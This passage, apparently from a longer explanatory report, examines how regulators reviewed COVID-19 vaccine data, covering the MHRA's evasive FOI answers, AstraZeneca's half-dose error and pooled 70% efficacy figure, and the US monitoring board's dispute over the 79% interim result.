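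The reform is now law. The Council of the EU adopted its position on 28 September 2026 and the European Parliament gave final approval on 25 November, according to *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026), by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The new regulation replaces the one that contains Article 7(c). The Spanish news agency Europa Press reported in *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica* that the EU published the texts on 3 December, that they enter into force on 23 December, and that most provisions apply from December 2028.

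It is less clear what the final law requires on datasets. According to the EMA's (2026) summary of a forum in December 2025, Commission speakers said the legislation would enable "the submission of raw data to support scientific assessment". Enabling submission is weaker than requiring it for every application, so it is too early to say that the EU has adopted the FDA's approach.

The reform also shortens the standard scientific assessment from 210 days to 180. Participants in the pilot expected datasets to save time, because assessors could answer some of their own questions without waiting for the company. That is plausible for an experienced team, but an agency short of statistical programmers could leave many datasets unexamined if it has more data to review and less time.

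### Britain's authorisation

The MHRA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December 2020, before any other Western regulator, under a provision of British medicines law that allows temporary supply in an emergency. Like the EMA, it had run a rolling review. June Raine, its chief executive, said that preparations had begun in June and the interim results had arrived on 10 November. The MHRA also took advice from the Commission on Human Medicines, a group of independent experts, and from a working group on the benefits and risks of vaccines.

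Anthony Fauci, the director of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, criticised the speed. He told Fox News on 3 December that Britain had not reviewed the vaccine as carefully as the FDA, and suggested that it had accepted Pfizer's data without close scrutiny. Later that day he apologised on the BBC, saying that he had great confidence in Britain's scientists and regulators and had not meant to imply sloppiness, although he still thought the American process took longer for good reasons. The MHRA replied that it had assessed the data rigorously in the shortest time possible, and had saved time by running stages in parallel without skipping any.

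Fauci criticised both the speed and the depth of the MHRA's review. The MHRA had a good answer on speed, because the FDA authorised the vaccine only nine days later and spent part of that time preparing a public briefing document and holding an advisers' meeting. Those steps gave outsiders a chance to see the evidence, but they do not show that FDA staff had examined the trial more carefully.

Neither the apology nor the MHRA's defence did much to settle how deeply the data were examined. A regulator can assess a company's tables rigorously without recalculating them, so the defence could be entirely true even if the MHRA's staff had never looked at the raw data.

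A few months later, someone sent the MHRA a freedom-of-information request about the Pfizer and AstraZeneca vaccines. The requester asked for any documents in which the agency had sought patient-level data, confirmation of whether it held the roughly 70,000 records, and evidence that anyone had analysed them. If the agency had not sought the data, the requester asked it to confirm that "no request for raw data from the sponsor was made".

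The agency's answers, in MHRA's *Freedom of Information request (FOI 21-632)* (2021), avoided all three points:

- On whether it had asked for the data, it replied that the trials followed good clinical practice and that *the sponsor* had access to the raw data.
- On whether it held the data, it replied that it "is permitted access to any pertinent raw data", which companies usually supply electronically.
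- On whether it had analysed them, it replied that staff had analysed the clinical trial data "as they would be for any marketing authorisation application". A fuller answer would exceed the 24 working hours that the law allows for such requests.

The MHRA thus confirmed only that it had a right of access. It did not say whether it had requested, received or re-analysed patient-level data. Its evasive answers make me think it probably did not re-analyse the data, since an agency that had done so could have said so in a sentence. But a customer service office wrote the letter, and such offices can be vague whatever the facts are.

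The agency also hoped the requester would take reassurance from approvals by "many regulatory agencies around the world". Those approvals do offer some reassurance, since assessors in several countries had looked for problems and might have noticed different ones. But if most of them worked from the same company tables, they could all have missed the same mistake, and their approvals would be weaker evidence than the same number of separate calculations.

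### What the EMA found in the manufacturing data

Besides re-analysing raw data, a regulator can find problems by examining other evidence, as the EMA did when it reviewed Pfizer's vaccine. *Avoiding the Subject*, an article by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a US watchdog group, compared what the EMA and the FDA disclosed about the vaccine's manufacture. The EMA's public assessment was 140 pages long and described concerns that had at one point been major objections.

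Much of the discussion concerned the vaccine's active ingredient, mRNA, a strand of genetic material that carries the instructions for making the virus's spike protein. A broken strand cannot carry the full instructions, so manufacturers measure "RNA integrity", roughly the share of strands that are intact. The EMA reported irregular forms of the mRNA, differences between batches, particles in the vaccine, and, in recent batches, impurities related to the lipids (the fatty substances that coat the mRNA). It judged the risk that irregularities could cause "unwanted immunological events" to be low.

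The agency concluded that the benefits of making the vaccine available immediately outweighed the risks of missing data, and it attached "specific obligations" to the authorisation. Pfizer and BioNTech had to introduce a strategy for controlling the lipid-related impurities, analyse RNA integrity further and provide more information on how they tested the vaccine's potency.

Patient-level data would have been little help here, because the trial records showed what happened to people who received the doses used in the trial. Manufacturing reviewers had to judge from laboratory tests whether later batches would be the same product. The FDA's decision memo records that the manufacturing process changed during development, at least partly to make larger batches. So the EMA's objections are good evidence that its review was probing, but they don't show whether its assessors would have caught a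 mistake in Pfizer's count of COVID-19 cases.

The FDA disclosed much less on this subject. At the advisers' meeting on 10 December, Doran Fink, an FDA official, said the agency had reviewed the manufacturing data and found them adequate, and that it would not discuss them in detail. The public version of the decision memo has redactions in its manufacturing section and mentions no such concerns. When POGO asked why, a spokesperson repeated that the agency had found the information adequate and pointed to 2008 guidance under which the FDA treats manufacturing quality information as exempt from disclosure. The EMA removed commercially confidential details from its own report but still published a good deal on the subject.

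One member of the FDA's advisory committee told POGO anonymously that they would have wanted the information before voting. Patrick Moore, a microbiologist on the committee, thought the FDA should have shared it, although he was "not terribly concerned" and did not expect it to have changed the outcome. Mark Sawyer, a paediatrician, trusted that the FDA would have raised anything worrying. POGO did not dispute the decision to authorise the vaccine.

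Although the FDA was silent about the problems, it may well have known everything that the EMA later published. POGO found indications that the two agencies were in contact about manufacturing quality as early as November.

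## What was wrong with AstraZeneca's first announcement?

On 23 November 2020, AstraZeneca announced three efficacy figures, whereas Pfizer and Moderna had each announced one. Efficacy was 90% in people who had a half dose and then a full dose, 62% in people who had two full doses, and 70% on average. The trial data support all three figures, but the average did not describe either regimen that people might receive. The half dose had also resulted from a measurement error, but the company presented it as a "dosing regimen".

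Scientists at the University of Oxford had developed the vaccine, which uses a harmless chimpanzee cold virus to carry the genetic instructions for the coronavirus's spike protein. AstraZeneca licensed it in May 2020. Oxford kept running the trials, while the company helped analyse the results and applied for approvals, according to *Witness Statement of Dr Justin Green* (2024), AstraZeneca's evidence to Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic.

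### What the company announced

AstraZeneca's release to the stock exchange, *AZD1222 vaccine met primary efficacy endpoint in preventing COVID-19* (2020), had an accurate headline. Below it, the company said that one of the two regimens had shown "a better profile" and that no vaccinated participant had been hospitalised or had severe COVID-19. The University of Oxford's more excited release, *Oxford University breakthrough on global COVID-19 vaccine* (2020), led with the average efficacy across the two regimens, which it gave as 70.4%.

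The trade magazine American Pharmaceutical Review reprinted the paragraph with the main results in *AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Meets Primary Efficacy Endpoint*. The paragraph gives the number of participants for each regimen (2,741 and 8,895) and describes every result as statistically significant, meaning that chance would rarely produce it if the vaccine did nothing. It leaves out confidence intervals and the split of cases between the vaccine and control groups. *Safety and efficacy of the ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 vaccine (AZD1222) against SARS-CoV-2* (Voysey, Clemens and colleagues, 2021) included both when it reported the trials in full 15 days later in the medical journal *The Lancet*.

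| Regimen | Cases, vaccine | Cases, control | Efficacy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half dose, then full dose | 3 of 1,367 | 30 of 1,374 | 90.0% | 67.4% to 97.0% |
| Two full doses | 27 of 4,440 | 71 of 4,455 | 62.1% | 41.0% to 75.7% |
| Both combined | 30 of 5,807 | 101 of 5,829 | 70.4% | 54.8% to 80.6% |

The interval in the bottom row is 95.8% because the statisticians had to allow for a later final analysis. Efficacy calculated directly from these counts is 89.9%, 61.8% and 70.2%. The published figures differ slightly because they are adjusted for age, country and length of follow-up.

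AstraZeneca's claim about hospital admissions was too broad because its headline gave no starting date for the count. Voysey and colleagues counted 2 COVID-19 admissions in the vaccine group and 16 in the control group from the first dose onwards. The vaccine group had no admissions, against 10 in the control group, only when counting began in the fourth week. Of the two vaccinated participants admitted, one had a case dated to the day of the first injection and the other ten days after it. These cases are hardly evidence against the vaccine, which had had little or no time to work. Pfizer had also given no starting date for its count of severe cases.

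The company also wrote that no serious safety events related to the vaccine "have been confirmed", which left open whether any were suspected. Oxford had paused the trials in September after a vaccinated participant developed symptoms of transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord. Voysey and colleagues listed one such case in the vaccine group as possibly related to vaccination. Serious events overall were about equally common in the two groups, with 84 in the vaccine group and 91 in the control group.

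### How the half dose arose

The half dose began with a disagreement between two ways of counting virus particles. The Lancet paper and Dawn's *'Potency miscalculation'* (2020), a Reuters investigation that the Pakistani newspaper carried, give the sequence:

1. In May 2020 Oxford received batch K.0011 from its Italian manufacturer, IRBM/Advent. The manufacturer had measured the concentration with quantitative PCR, a genetic test. Oxford measured it again by spectrophotometry, which estimates the amount of virus from how much ultraviolet light the liquid absorbs. Oxford's reading was more than twice as high.
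2. Oxford trusted its own reading, partly because it had used the same method in its earlier trial. With the MHRA's permission, it reduced the volume of each injection. By Oxford's measure, an injection then contained the intended 50 billion virus particles. By the manufacturer's measure, it contained 22 billion.
3. Volunteers began to receive these injections on 31 May and had milder side effects than the researchers had expected.
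4. Oxford discovered that an emulsifier in the vaccine, polysorbate 80, had distorted the light reading. The manufacturer's figure was the accurate one, so the volunteers had received a little under half the intended dose.
5. On 5 June Oxford amended the trial's protocol, again with the MHRA's approval. It kept the half-dose group and added a group that would receive full doses.

Oxford's original choice was defensible. It could not yet tell which reading was wrong, so it used the one that risked giving too little vaccine. If it had used the PCR figure and the light reading had been right, volunteers would have received about 114 billion particles, more than double the intended dose. Voysey and colleagues wrote that the chosen dose was within a safe range by either method.

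### Was it a mistake?

The people responsible have given conflicting accounts of this episode:

- **8 June 2020.** Andrew Pollard, the trial's chief investigator, wrote to the volunteers, about 1,500 of whom had received the wrong dose. According to The Express Tribune's *‘Oxford kept Covid-19 vaccine trial volunteers in dark about dosing error’*, a later Reuters investigation, the letter acknowledged no error and presented the change as a chance to learn how the vaccine worked at different doses.
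- **17 November.** In their joint statistical plan, Oxford and AstraZeneca described the discrepancy as "a potency miscalculation". The plan became public three weeks later, deep in more than 1,100 pages of appendices to the Lancet paper.
- **After the announcement.** Mene Pangalos, an executive at AstraZeneca, spoke of a "dosing error" and of "serendipity". Pascal Soriot, the chief executive, said that "it was not a mistake". At Oxford, Sarah Gilbert denied any "mix-up in dosing", and Adrian Hill said that the researchers had chosen the lower dose deliberately.
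- **Early 2021.** An Oxford spokesperson said that the half-dose group was "unplanned", but also that the university had "not stated that a dosing error occurred".
- **2024.** Green told the inquiry that some participants had "incorrectly received a half dose".

Oxford's denials are partly true. Its researchers knew from the start that the two measurements differed, and they discussed the choice with the regulator. Recruitment to the half-dose group also continued until 10 June, so some of the last volunteers probably received a dose that staff knew to be low. But the earlier volunteers received less than half the intended dose because of a faulty measurement, which most people would call a mistake.

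The letter to volunteers is harder to defend than the measurement. People in a trial are supposed to learn about changes to it, but Arthur Caplan, a medical ethicist at New York University, thought the letter buried the important facts "in a snowstorm of verbiage". An ethics committee had approved the letter, and Reuters found no suggestion of any risk to the volunteers' health. Guido Rasi, who had just stepped down as head of the EMA, told Reuters he thought the vaccine was much better than its makers' communication.

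### What the average describes

The 70% is an odd sort of average. The midpoint of 62.1% and 90.0% is 76%. Weighting each regimen by its number of participants gives 68.7%. The published figure effectively weights each regimen by the number of cases in its control group:

(30 × 90.0% + 71 × 62.1%) ÷ 101 = 70.4%

When the vaccine and control groups are about equal in size, the efficacy formula gives more weight to the regimen with more cases among its controls. The headline number therefore depended partly on how many volunteers Oxford had recruited before it noticed the error. If Oxford had noticed later and the half-dose regimen had also reached 71 control cases, AstraZeneca would have announced an average of 76%, even with each regimen's efficacy unchanged.

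Such an average is useful if both regimens work equally well and their results differ only by chance, because 70.4% is then the best single estimate for either. But AstraZeneca had also announced that one regimen looked better. If it was better, 70.4% was too high for people who would get two full doses and too low for those who would get the half dose first.

### Why the 90% figure was hard to interpret

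Oxford had randomly assigned volunteers to the vaccine or a control injection, so comparing the 3 cases in the vaccine group with the 30 in the control group is a fair test of whether the half-dose regimen worked. But volunteers got a half or a full first dose depending on when and where they joined, not at random, and the two dose groups differed in other ways that could have affected the results, a problem known as confounding.

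| | Half dose, then full (UK) | Two full doses (UK) | Two full doses (Brazil) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,741 | 4,807 | 4,088 |
| Aged over 55 | 0% | 21% | 10% |
| Median gap between doses | 84 days | 69 days | 36 days |
| Health or social care workers | 91% | 61% | 88% |
| Efficacy | 90.0% | 60.3% | 64.2% |

The long gaps between doses were another accident. Oxford had planned a single dose for the younger British volunteers. It decided to add a second only in July, after early volunteers had responded strongly to a second dose, and then had to wait for a new batch. In its release, AstraZeneca described the injections as "at least one month apart", which was true but could mislead. More than half of the half-dose group waited at least 12 weeks for the second injection, and fewer than 1% had it within eight weeks. A health ministry that gave a half dose and then a full dose one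 month later would have used a schedule that almost no one in the trial had received.

*The Lancet*'s reviewers and editors asked for comparisons that took account of these differences. Age explained very little. When Voysey and colleagues excluded British participants over 55 from the full-dose group, efficacy in that group fell only from 60.3% to 59.3%. A small change was to be expected, since very few of the cases had occurred in older people.

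The gap between doses mattered more. Among British participants aged 18 to 55 who had waited more than eight weeks between doses, two full doses had an efficacy of 65.6%, with a confidence interval from 24.5% to 84.4%. That is still well below 90%, but the evidence for a real difference had become weak. If the two regimens were equally good, a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance about one time in 100 before any matching, and about one time in 12 after matching for age and gap.

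The 90% was fragile as well, because it depended on three cases. With six, it would have been 80%.

Voysey and colleagues offered some evidence that the half dose was better. British volunteers took weekly swabs at home, which picked up infections without reported symptoms. Efficacy against these was 58.9% for the half-dose regimen (7 cases against 17) and 3.8% for two full doses (22 against 23). The immune system can also attack the cold virus that carries the vaccine, so a smaller first dose might plausibly provoke less of this response and let the second dose work better. Neither argument separates the effect of the dose from that of the gap between doses, though, because the swabs came from the same two groups. A later Oxford analysis, *Single-dose administration and the influence of the timing of the booster dose*, attributed the high figure partly to the longer gap.

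### Oxford's case for pooling

Oxford was running four trials, two in Britain and one each in Brazil and South Africa. Only the larger British trial and the Brazilian one had the five cases that the plan required for inclusion in the efficacy analysis. Besides dose and timing, these two trials differed in their control injections. In Britain, the control group received a meningitis vaccine at both visits, so that sore arms would not reveal who had received the COVID-19 vaccine. In Brazil, the second control injection was salt water, which made it easier for participants to guess which group they were in. Both trials were single-blind, meaning that participants did not know their group but some staff might. The reviewers who decided what counted as a case did not know which group participants were in.

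The argument for combining them was reasonable, since more cases give a more precise estimate and two countries give a broader test of the vaccine than one. Voysey and colleagues wrote that they had settled the plan with regulators, including the MHRA and the EMA, before anyone analysed the results. There is also no sign that Oxford included the half-dose group to make the vaccine look better. The initial worry was that a half dose would work less well, and regulators accepted the group because the two regimens had produced similar levels of antibodies.

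The other reason for pooling was speed. Oxford and the regulators agreed to it when there was little COVID-19 in Britain and cases were accumulating slowly. Pollard (2024), in *Witness Statement of Professor Sir Andrew Pollard*, told the inquiry that about 10,000 people a day were dying worldwide in 2020, so waiting for statistical certainty risked more deaths.

By November, the shortage of cases was over, and the problem with the announcement was that it combined results from different doses. Oxford had planned its first analysis for when there were 53 cases among people assigned to two full doses or the matching control, and after a surge of infections in October there were 98. Efficacy in that group was 62.1%, with an interval starting at 41.0%, which comfortably met the FDA's threshold. Combining the countries had done no obvious harm, since the British and Brazilian results for two full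 doses were close, at 60.3% and 64.2%.

Oxford and AstraZeneca had to report the 70.4% figure because it came from the primary analysis they had committed to, and such plans exist to prevent researchers from dropping a result after seeing the data. But they could have reported it without leading the announcement with it.

### What the regulators did with the data

The MHRA authorised the vaccine on 30 December 2020, according to its *FOI 23/030* (2023), though Green gives 29 December. It approved two full doses, 4 to 12 weeks apart. The Express Tribune reported that the agency accepted the pooled result but not the half-dose regimen, because it saw no "persuasive evidence of a real difference" between the two regimens. This position is consistent, because if the regimens work equally well, the pooled figure is the best estimate for both and there is no reason to prefer the less tested one.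 Green gives similar reasons: far more people had received two full doses, and the company's large trial in the United States was not using the half dose.

According to RAPS, the MHRA told health professionals that a longer interval between doses produced a stronger immune response and that the best efficacy data were for a second dose after 8 to 12 weeks. Britain then planned to give second doses at 12 weeks, although the longer interval had begun as a side effect of changed plans and manufacturing delays.

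The EMA recommended the vaccine on 29 January 2021 and left the half-dose group out of its estimate. It used only the British and Brazilian trials, and only people who had received two full doses 4 to 12 weeks apart, because that was the regimen it was approving. BioPharma-Reporter's *EMA recommends CMA for AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine* (2021) quoted the agency's counts of 64 cases among 5,258 vaccinated people and 154 among 5,210 in the control group, an efficacy of 59.5%. (Another version of the agency's statement, from the EMA (2021), has slightly higher counts and an efficacy of 59.6%.)

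Slides from the EMA give a confidence interval of 45.8% to 69.7% for this estimate. They also show an efficacy of 62.6% for two full doses regardless of the time between them, so most of the drop from 70% to 60% came from excluding the half-dose group. Restricting the timing lowered the estimate by another three points. The result for two full doses had barely changed from 62.1% in November, although there were now more than twice as many cases.

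Reuters described the EMA as having lowered the reported efficacy. The EMA's estimate was lower than the headline number, but it was close to the 62% that AstraZeneca had published in November, and the agency had not found a miscalculation. For anyone deciding whether to have the vaccine, the EMA's figure was more useful than the pooled one because it did not depend on the two regimens being equally good.

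The FDA did not authorise the vaccine on these data and waited for the American trial. On the day of the announcement, NATAP, a US patient advocacy group, reposted press reports predicting that Britain and Europe could have the vaccine first. The reports also noted that the FDA would have to approve any new trial protocol, including a change to test the half dose in the United States.

### Older people

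The three percentages gave little information about the people most at risk from COVID-19. Oxford had waited until August to recruit British participants over 55 to the efficacy groups, and in Brazil only 16 people in the main analysis were 70 or over. Participants over 55 made up 12% of the analysis and five of its 131 cases. Voysey and colleagues wrote that they could not assess efficacy in this age group. Pfizer's trial, by contrast, had enough cases among over-65s to estimate efficacy for them separately.

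Regulators and advisers drew different conclusions from this gap. Germany's vaccine committee recommended the vaccine only for people under 65. The EMA recommended it for all adults and said it expected older people to have some protection. That expectation was reasonable because an earlier Oxford study had found that people over 55 produced antibodies after vaccination, but antibodies are indirect evidence of protection. The EMA also required AstraZeneca to submit results from the American trial to confirm efficacy in older people, according to its *Assessment report on the annual renewal of the conditional marketing authorisation* (2021).

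The lack of data left room for a damaging rumour. In January 2021 two German newspapers reported that officials expected the vaccine to protect fewer than 10% of people over 65. According to Channel 4, the German government suggested that someone had confused efficacy with the proportion of trial participants aged 56 to 69, which was about 8%. One of the newspapers, *Handelsblatt*, denied any such confusion. The trials had too few cases in older people to support or directly refute such a low figure.

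### Which faults could review correct?

The faults in the trial were the hardest to fix. Oxford had given some volunteers the wrong dose, had not randomly assigned people to the two regimens, and had recruited older people late. Even with every participant's records, a regulator could not have compared the doses fairly. Only more data could help, and until then reviewers could at most limit what anyone claimed.

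The announcement was easier to correct. *The Lancet*'s reviewers and editors obtained the comparisons by age and by the gap between doses within about two weeks, before any regulator had made a decision. The EMA then published an estimate for the regimen it had approved. Neither the MHRA nor the EMA adopted the half-dose regimen, despite its reported efficacy of 90%.

The public relied much more on journalists to understand the error. The MHRA had known about the half dose since June, because Oxford had needed its permission to continue. When Reuters asked about it in December, the agency said the information was "commercially confidential". Reporters pieced the story together from the Lancet appendices and a freedom-of-information request.

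AstraZeneca already had the data to avoid most of the confusion on the day of the announcement. It could have led with the 62% efficacy of two full doses (confidence interval 41% to 76%) and reported the 90% figure as an unplanned result in people aged 55 or under, most of whom had waited about three months for their second dose.

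## Why did the US trial's monitors dispute AstraZeneca's figure?

AstraZeneca's American trial was meant to answer questions that Oxford's trials had left open. It had a simpler design, with two full doses four weeks apart, and more than a fifth of its participants were 65 or over. The company announced the first result, an efficacy of 79%, on 22 March 2021. The trial's monitoring board, which had access to the unblinded results, objected the same day because it thought newer data pointed to a lower figure.

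### Four days in March

AstraZeneca's *AZD1222 US Phase III trial met primary efficacy endpoint in preventing COVID-19* (2021) based the 79% figure on 141 cases among 32,449 participants in the United States, Chile and Peru. The company also reported 80% efficacy in people aged 65 and over, and 100% against severe disease and hospitalisation. It called the analysis interim and said it would send the primary analysis to the FDA in the coming weeks. It did not give a confidence interval, the split of cases between the vaccine and placebo groups, or the date it stopped counting cases.

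Late that day the board sent a two-page letter to the company and federal officials. The board complained that the company had chosen the data "most favorable for the study as opposed to the most recent and most complete", according to the Washington Post account carried in The Nation Thailand's *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data that overstated effectiveness* (2021). It added that such choices "erode public trust in the scientific process". The board put the vaccine's efficacy between 69% and 74%, according to Jordan News' *US health officials question AstraZeneca vaccine trial results* (2021), which drew on the New York Times.

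The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the federal institute that had set up the board, made the concern public just after midnight. In a statement reproduced in Nordic Life Science's *NIAID statement on AZD1222 US Phase III trial data* (2021), it wrote that AstraZeneca "may have included outdated information", but it gave no efficacy figure and did not explain what was out of date. Mene Pangalos, the executive in charge of the vaccine, learned of the statement at about five in the morning, when his chief executive rang from Australia, according to Bloomberg Businessweek.

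AstraZeneca replied on Tuesday that the 79% came from a "pre-specified interim analysis with a data cut-off of 17 February". It said a preliminary look at the later data had given consistent results, and promised the primary analysis within 48 hours.

AstraZeneca's *AZD1222 US Phase III Primary Analysis Confirms Safety and Efficacy* (2021) reported a new figure of 76%, based on 190 cases. This time the company gave a confidence interval and warned that the number might change slightly, because 14 possible or probable cases were still under review. Paton and Cortez (2021), in *AstraZeneca revises vaccine efficacy down to 76% after criticism*, pointed out that the company had again left out how many cases were in each group. Six months later, Falsey, Sobieszczyk and Hirsch (2021), in *Phase 3 Safety and Efficacy of AZD1222 (ChAdOx1 nCoV-19) Covid-19 Vaccine*, published those counts in the *New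 England Journal of Medicine* and reported a final efficacy of 74.0%.

| Published | Data up to | Cases | Efficacy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March | 17 February | 141 | 79% | none given |
| 25 March | 5 March | 190, with 14 undecided | 76% | 68% to 82% |
| 29 September | 5 March | 203 (73 vaccine v 130 placebo) | 74.0% | 65.3% to 80.5% |

In the final count, there were 73 cases among 17,662 vaccinated people and 130 among 8,550 people who received the placebo. Comparing only the case counts understates the vaccine's effect, because about twice as many people received the vaccine as the placebo.

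### Which cases were in the count

All three figures came from real data in the same trial. They differ because of when the count stopped and how many suspected illnesses the adjudicators had reviewed by then. Adjudicators decide whether each illness meets the trial's definition of a case, which takes time, so a running trial always has some illnesses awaiting a decision.

AstraZeneca's plan required at least 75 adjudicated cases for the interim analysis and at least 150 for the primary one. The interim analysis had 141, nearly enough for the primary analysis. The company announced the interim result 17 days after the cut-off date for the primary analysis, when the cases for that analysis had already occurred but the adjudicators had not finished with them.

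The board had worried for weeks about how many possible and probable cases were still undecided. When its members first saw the February data, they called the 79% figure "unstable" for this reason. At a later meeting they saw data up to 16 March, which gave 75%, and noted that another 33 undecided cases could lower the figure to 69%. The board had also twice asked the company to decide more rigorously what counted as a case, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AstraZeneca misrepresented COVID-19 vaccine data, oversight panel says*, which cited the New York Times.

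So the bottom of the board's range depended on how the undecided cases turned out. The final figure of 74.0% was at the top of the range, though it used the earlier cut-off of 5 March. It was five points below AstraZeneca's first figure.

A difference of five points is well within what chance could produce. The rounded 79% figure implies that about 43 of the 141 interim cases were in the vaccine group, which gives a confidence interval of roughly 70% to 85%. (The same method closely reproduces the intervals that AstraZeneca published later.) If the company had published that interval on 22 March, neither 76% nor 74% would have been surprising, because both fall within it.

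But the three totals overlap, which hides how much the later cases differed from the earlier ones. If all 141 interim cases stayed in the final count, roughly 30 of the 62 added afterwards were in the vaccine group and 32 in the placebo group. Because the vaccine group had about twice as many people, that is an efficacy of around 55%, with an interval from about 25% to 75%. Some of the drop may be chance, and the published figures don't show whether anything else contributed. But they suggest the board was right to worry about the cases that hadn't yet been counted.

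### Was it selective reporting?

AstraZeneca had a reasonable defence. It had followed a plan fixed in advance, as a trial should. The newer cases were unverified, and reviewing 49 of them would normally take weeks, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. As a listed company, AstraZeneca had to disclose important results quickly, and European regulators were pressing it for data on older people. The board had cleared the interim analysis the previous Friday, but had advised the company to keep the unverified cases in mind.

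These reasons justify reporting the 79%, but AstraZeneca should also have said publicly that the number might fall, as it had already told officials in private. On the Sunday before the announcement, the company held a video call with Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, Francis Collins, the head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and other US officials. The company described the unverified cases and said that efficacy might drop by a couple of points overall and rise in older people. Nobody objected, according to people familiar with the call, but the board wasn't represented on it. Pangalos mentioned on Monday that more cases had come in, but the written release didn't warn that they could change the result. A one-sentence warning would have answered much of the board's complaint.

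The accounts differ on how much AstraZeneca knew before the announcement. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the board did not share its calculation of 69% to 74% until afterward. The Washington Post reported that the board had "strongly recommended" beforehand that the company resolve the 33 outstanding cases. Both could be true if the board made that recommendation before the announcement but shared its calculation only later.

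Some of the coverage went further than the evidence. ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021) reported that the board had accused AstraZeneca of deliberately misleading the public, and called the 79% "likely false". The quoted parts of the letter do not mention intent to deceive, and the 79% was correct for the verified cases up to 17 February. One federal official compared the company to a student who gets an A on the first quiz and a C overall, then tells his mother he got an A in the course. That comparison was harsh for a fall from 79% to 74%, both above the FDA's minimum of 50%.

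AstraZeneca had two sets of results, one verified and one more recent, and can fairly be accused of telling the public only about the set that made the vaccine look better. There is no sign that it chose the February cut-off because it gave a better result.

### Did going public do more harm than good?

Several scientists thought the American authorities had behaved worse than the company. Stephen Evans, a professor of pharmacoepidemiology in London, said that monitoring boards sometimes disagree with investigators, but usually in private, and called the public statement "unprecedented". In Technology Networks' *An Unforced Error*, Peter English, a British public health doctor, called the statement "shamefully bad communication" because NIAID had raised an alarm without explaining the problem, which invited speculation.

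The argument was about a few percentage points, and the board had raised no safety concern, but people immediately began to speculate about bigger problems. Evans wondered whether the vaccine had done badly against a new variant. Paul Griffin, an Australian vaccine researcher, told Cortez and Gale (2021, *AstraZeneca's U.S. COVID trial in doubt*) that he had the impression NIAID was alluding to "something very significant".

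Collins (2021), in *US phase 3 results enable FDA review of the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine*, written for the patient group HIV i-Base, accused the board of undermining confidence in the vaccine and of being "so far out" with its prediction. The second criticism now looks wrong, because the final figure fell inside the board's range. Collins had compared that range with the 76% figure of 25 March, when 14 cases were still undecided.

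Others blamed AstraZeneca. Angela Rasmussen, a virologist at Georgetown University, called the episode a "giant debacle" that was entirely the company's fault. Polly Roy, a virologist in London, saw nothing wrong with the vaccine but thought the company should not have given a precise number if it wasn't sure.

I think English was right to object to the vague statement. If NIAID had published the board's range, readers could have seen immediately how small the disagreement was. NIAID could also have called the company first. AstraZeneca's executives said nobody had contacted them to discuss the concerns before the letter arrived.

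It is harder to say whether the publicity did more harm than the misleading figure would have done. Critics plausibly predicted that it would put people off vaccination, but they spoke within days and had no measurements. Several European countries had suspended the vaccine the week before over reports of rare blood clots, so the dispute's separate effect would be hard to isolate. The benefit was modest, because AstraZeneca had already promised to send the primary analysis to the FDA and a journal. The publicity mainly gave the public a better figure within three days instead of several weeks.

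### Why the board could object

The board had seen evidence that the officials on Sunday's call had not. It had followed the unblinded results for months and saw them before the company did, while the officials had a presentation from AstraZeneca. On Monday, before he knew of the letter, Fauci said of the announcement that "numbers don't lie". On Tuesday he said the letter had shocked him.

The board's members also did not work for AstraZeneca. The NIH had appointed them, and the same board monitored every vaccine trial that the US government funded (Joffe, Babiker and colleagues, *Data and Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccine Clinical Trials*, 2021). The board had 11 members according to that paper, but 12 according to ACRP's *DSMB Reports How it Monitored the COVID-19 Vaccine Trials* (2021). Most of the members who wrote the first paper came from universities, though one worked at NIAID.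 They published it partly to assure the public that nobody had interfered with their work.

The board was more independent of the company than of the government, which had helped to fund the trial and had ordered 300 million doses. A government in that position would normally want good news about the vaccine. But Bloomberg Businessweek reported that some American officials had lost patience with AstraZeneca months earlier, after delays and confused communication. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that this influenced the board, and the final result supports its judgement about the data.

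The board needed a way to reach the public as well as access and independence. It wrote to AstraZeneca, NIAID and the agency that had paid for much of the trial, and NIAID could publish the concern without the company's consent. If the board had reported only to AstraZeneca, it might have written the same letter without anyone outside hearing of it. David DeMets, a biostatistician who had served on such boards for nearly half a century, said that they very rarely challenge a press release and that companies rarely present results that contradict their board's interpretation.

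Even so, outsiders could not check either side's figures in March. Neither the board nor NIAID published the data behind the 69% to 74% range, and AstraZeneca did not publish how the cases were divided between the vaccine and placebo groups. AstraZeneca and its contractor, IQVIA, also analysed the data for the journal article, so the final figure was partly the company's own work.

### What happened to the vaccine in the United States

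The completed analysis provided much of the evidence on older people that Oxford's trials had lacked. Among participants aged 65 and over, there were 5 cases in the vaccine group and 14 in the placebo group, for an efficacy of 83.5% (interval 54.2% to 94.1%). All eight severe cases were in the placebo group.

Falsey and colleagues corrected the claim of 100% efficacy against hospitalisation to 94.2%, because one vaccinated participant with COVID-19 went to hospital after an allergic reaction to an antibody treatment. With follow-up extended to 30 July, efficacy against symptomatic illness was 67.0%, according to *Durability of protection and immunogenicity of AZD1222 (ChAdOx1 nCoV-19) COVID-19 vaccine*.

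During the dispute, Pink Sheet's *AstraZeneca Vaccine's 'Big Gap'* described the episode as the latest threat to public trust in the vaccine. AstraZeneca had planned to apply for emergency authorisation in the first half of April 2021, when the United States already had three authorised vaccines and it was unclear what a fourth would add. Pink Sheet later reported that AstraZeneca would soon have waited longer to file than the makers of those three vaccines combined. The efficacy figure is unlikely to explain the delay, since even 69% was well above the FDA's 50% threshold. By September the vaccine was in use in more than 100 countries, but the FDA never authorised it.

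## Why do companies announce results by press release, and how reliable are the announcements?

AstraZeneca could not easily have kept its American result private while the adjudicators finished their work. A trial result can move a company's share price, so anyone who hears it early can profit at the expense of other investors. Securities law is meant to prevent this, and a press release is the usual way to tell everyone at once. Companies therefore announce results quickly, but they could legally post a fuller report on the same day, so the law doesn't explain why they announce so little.

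### What the law requires

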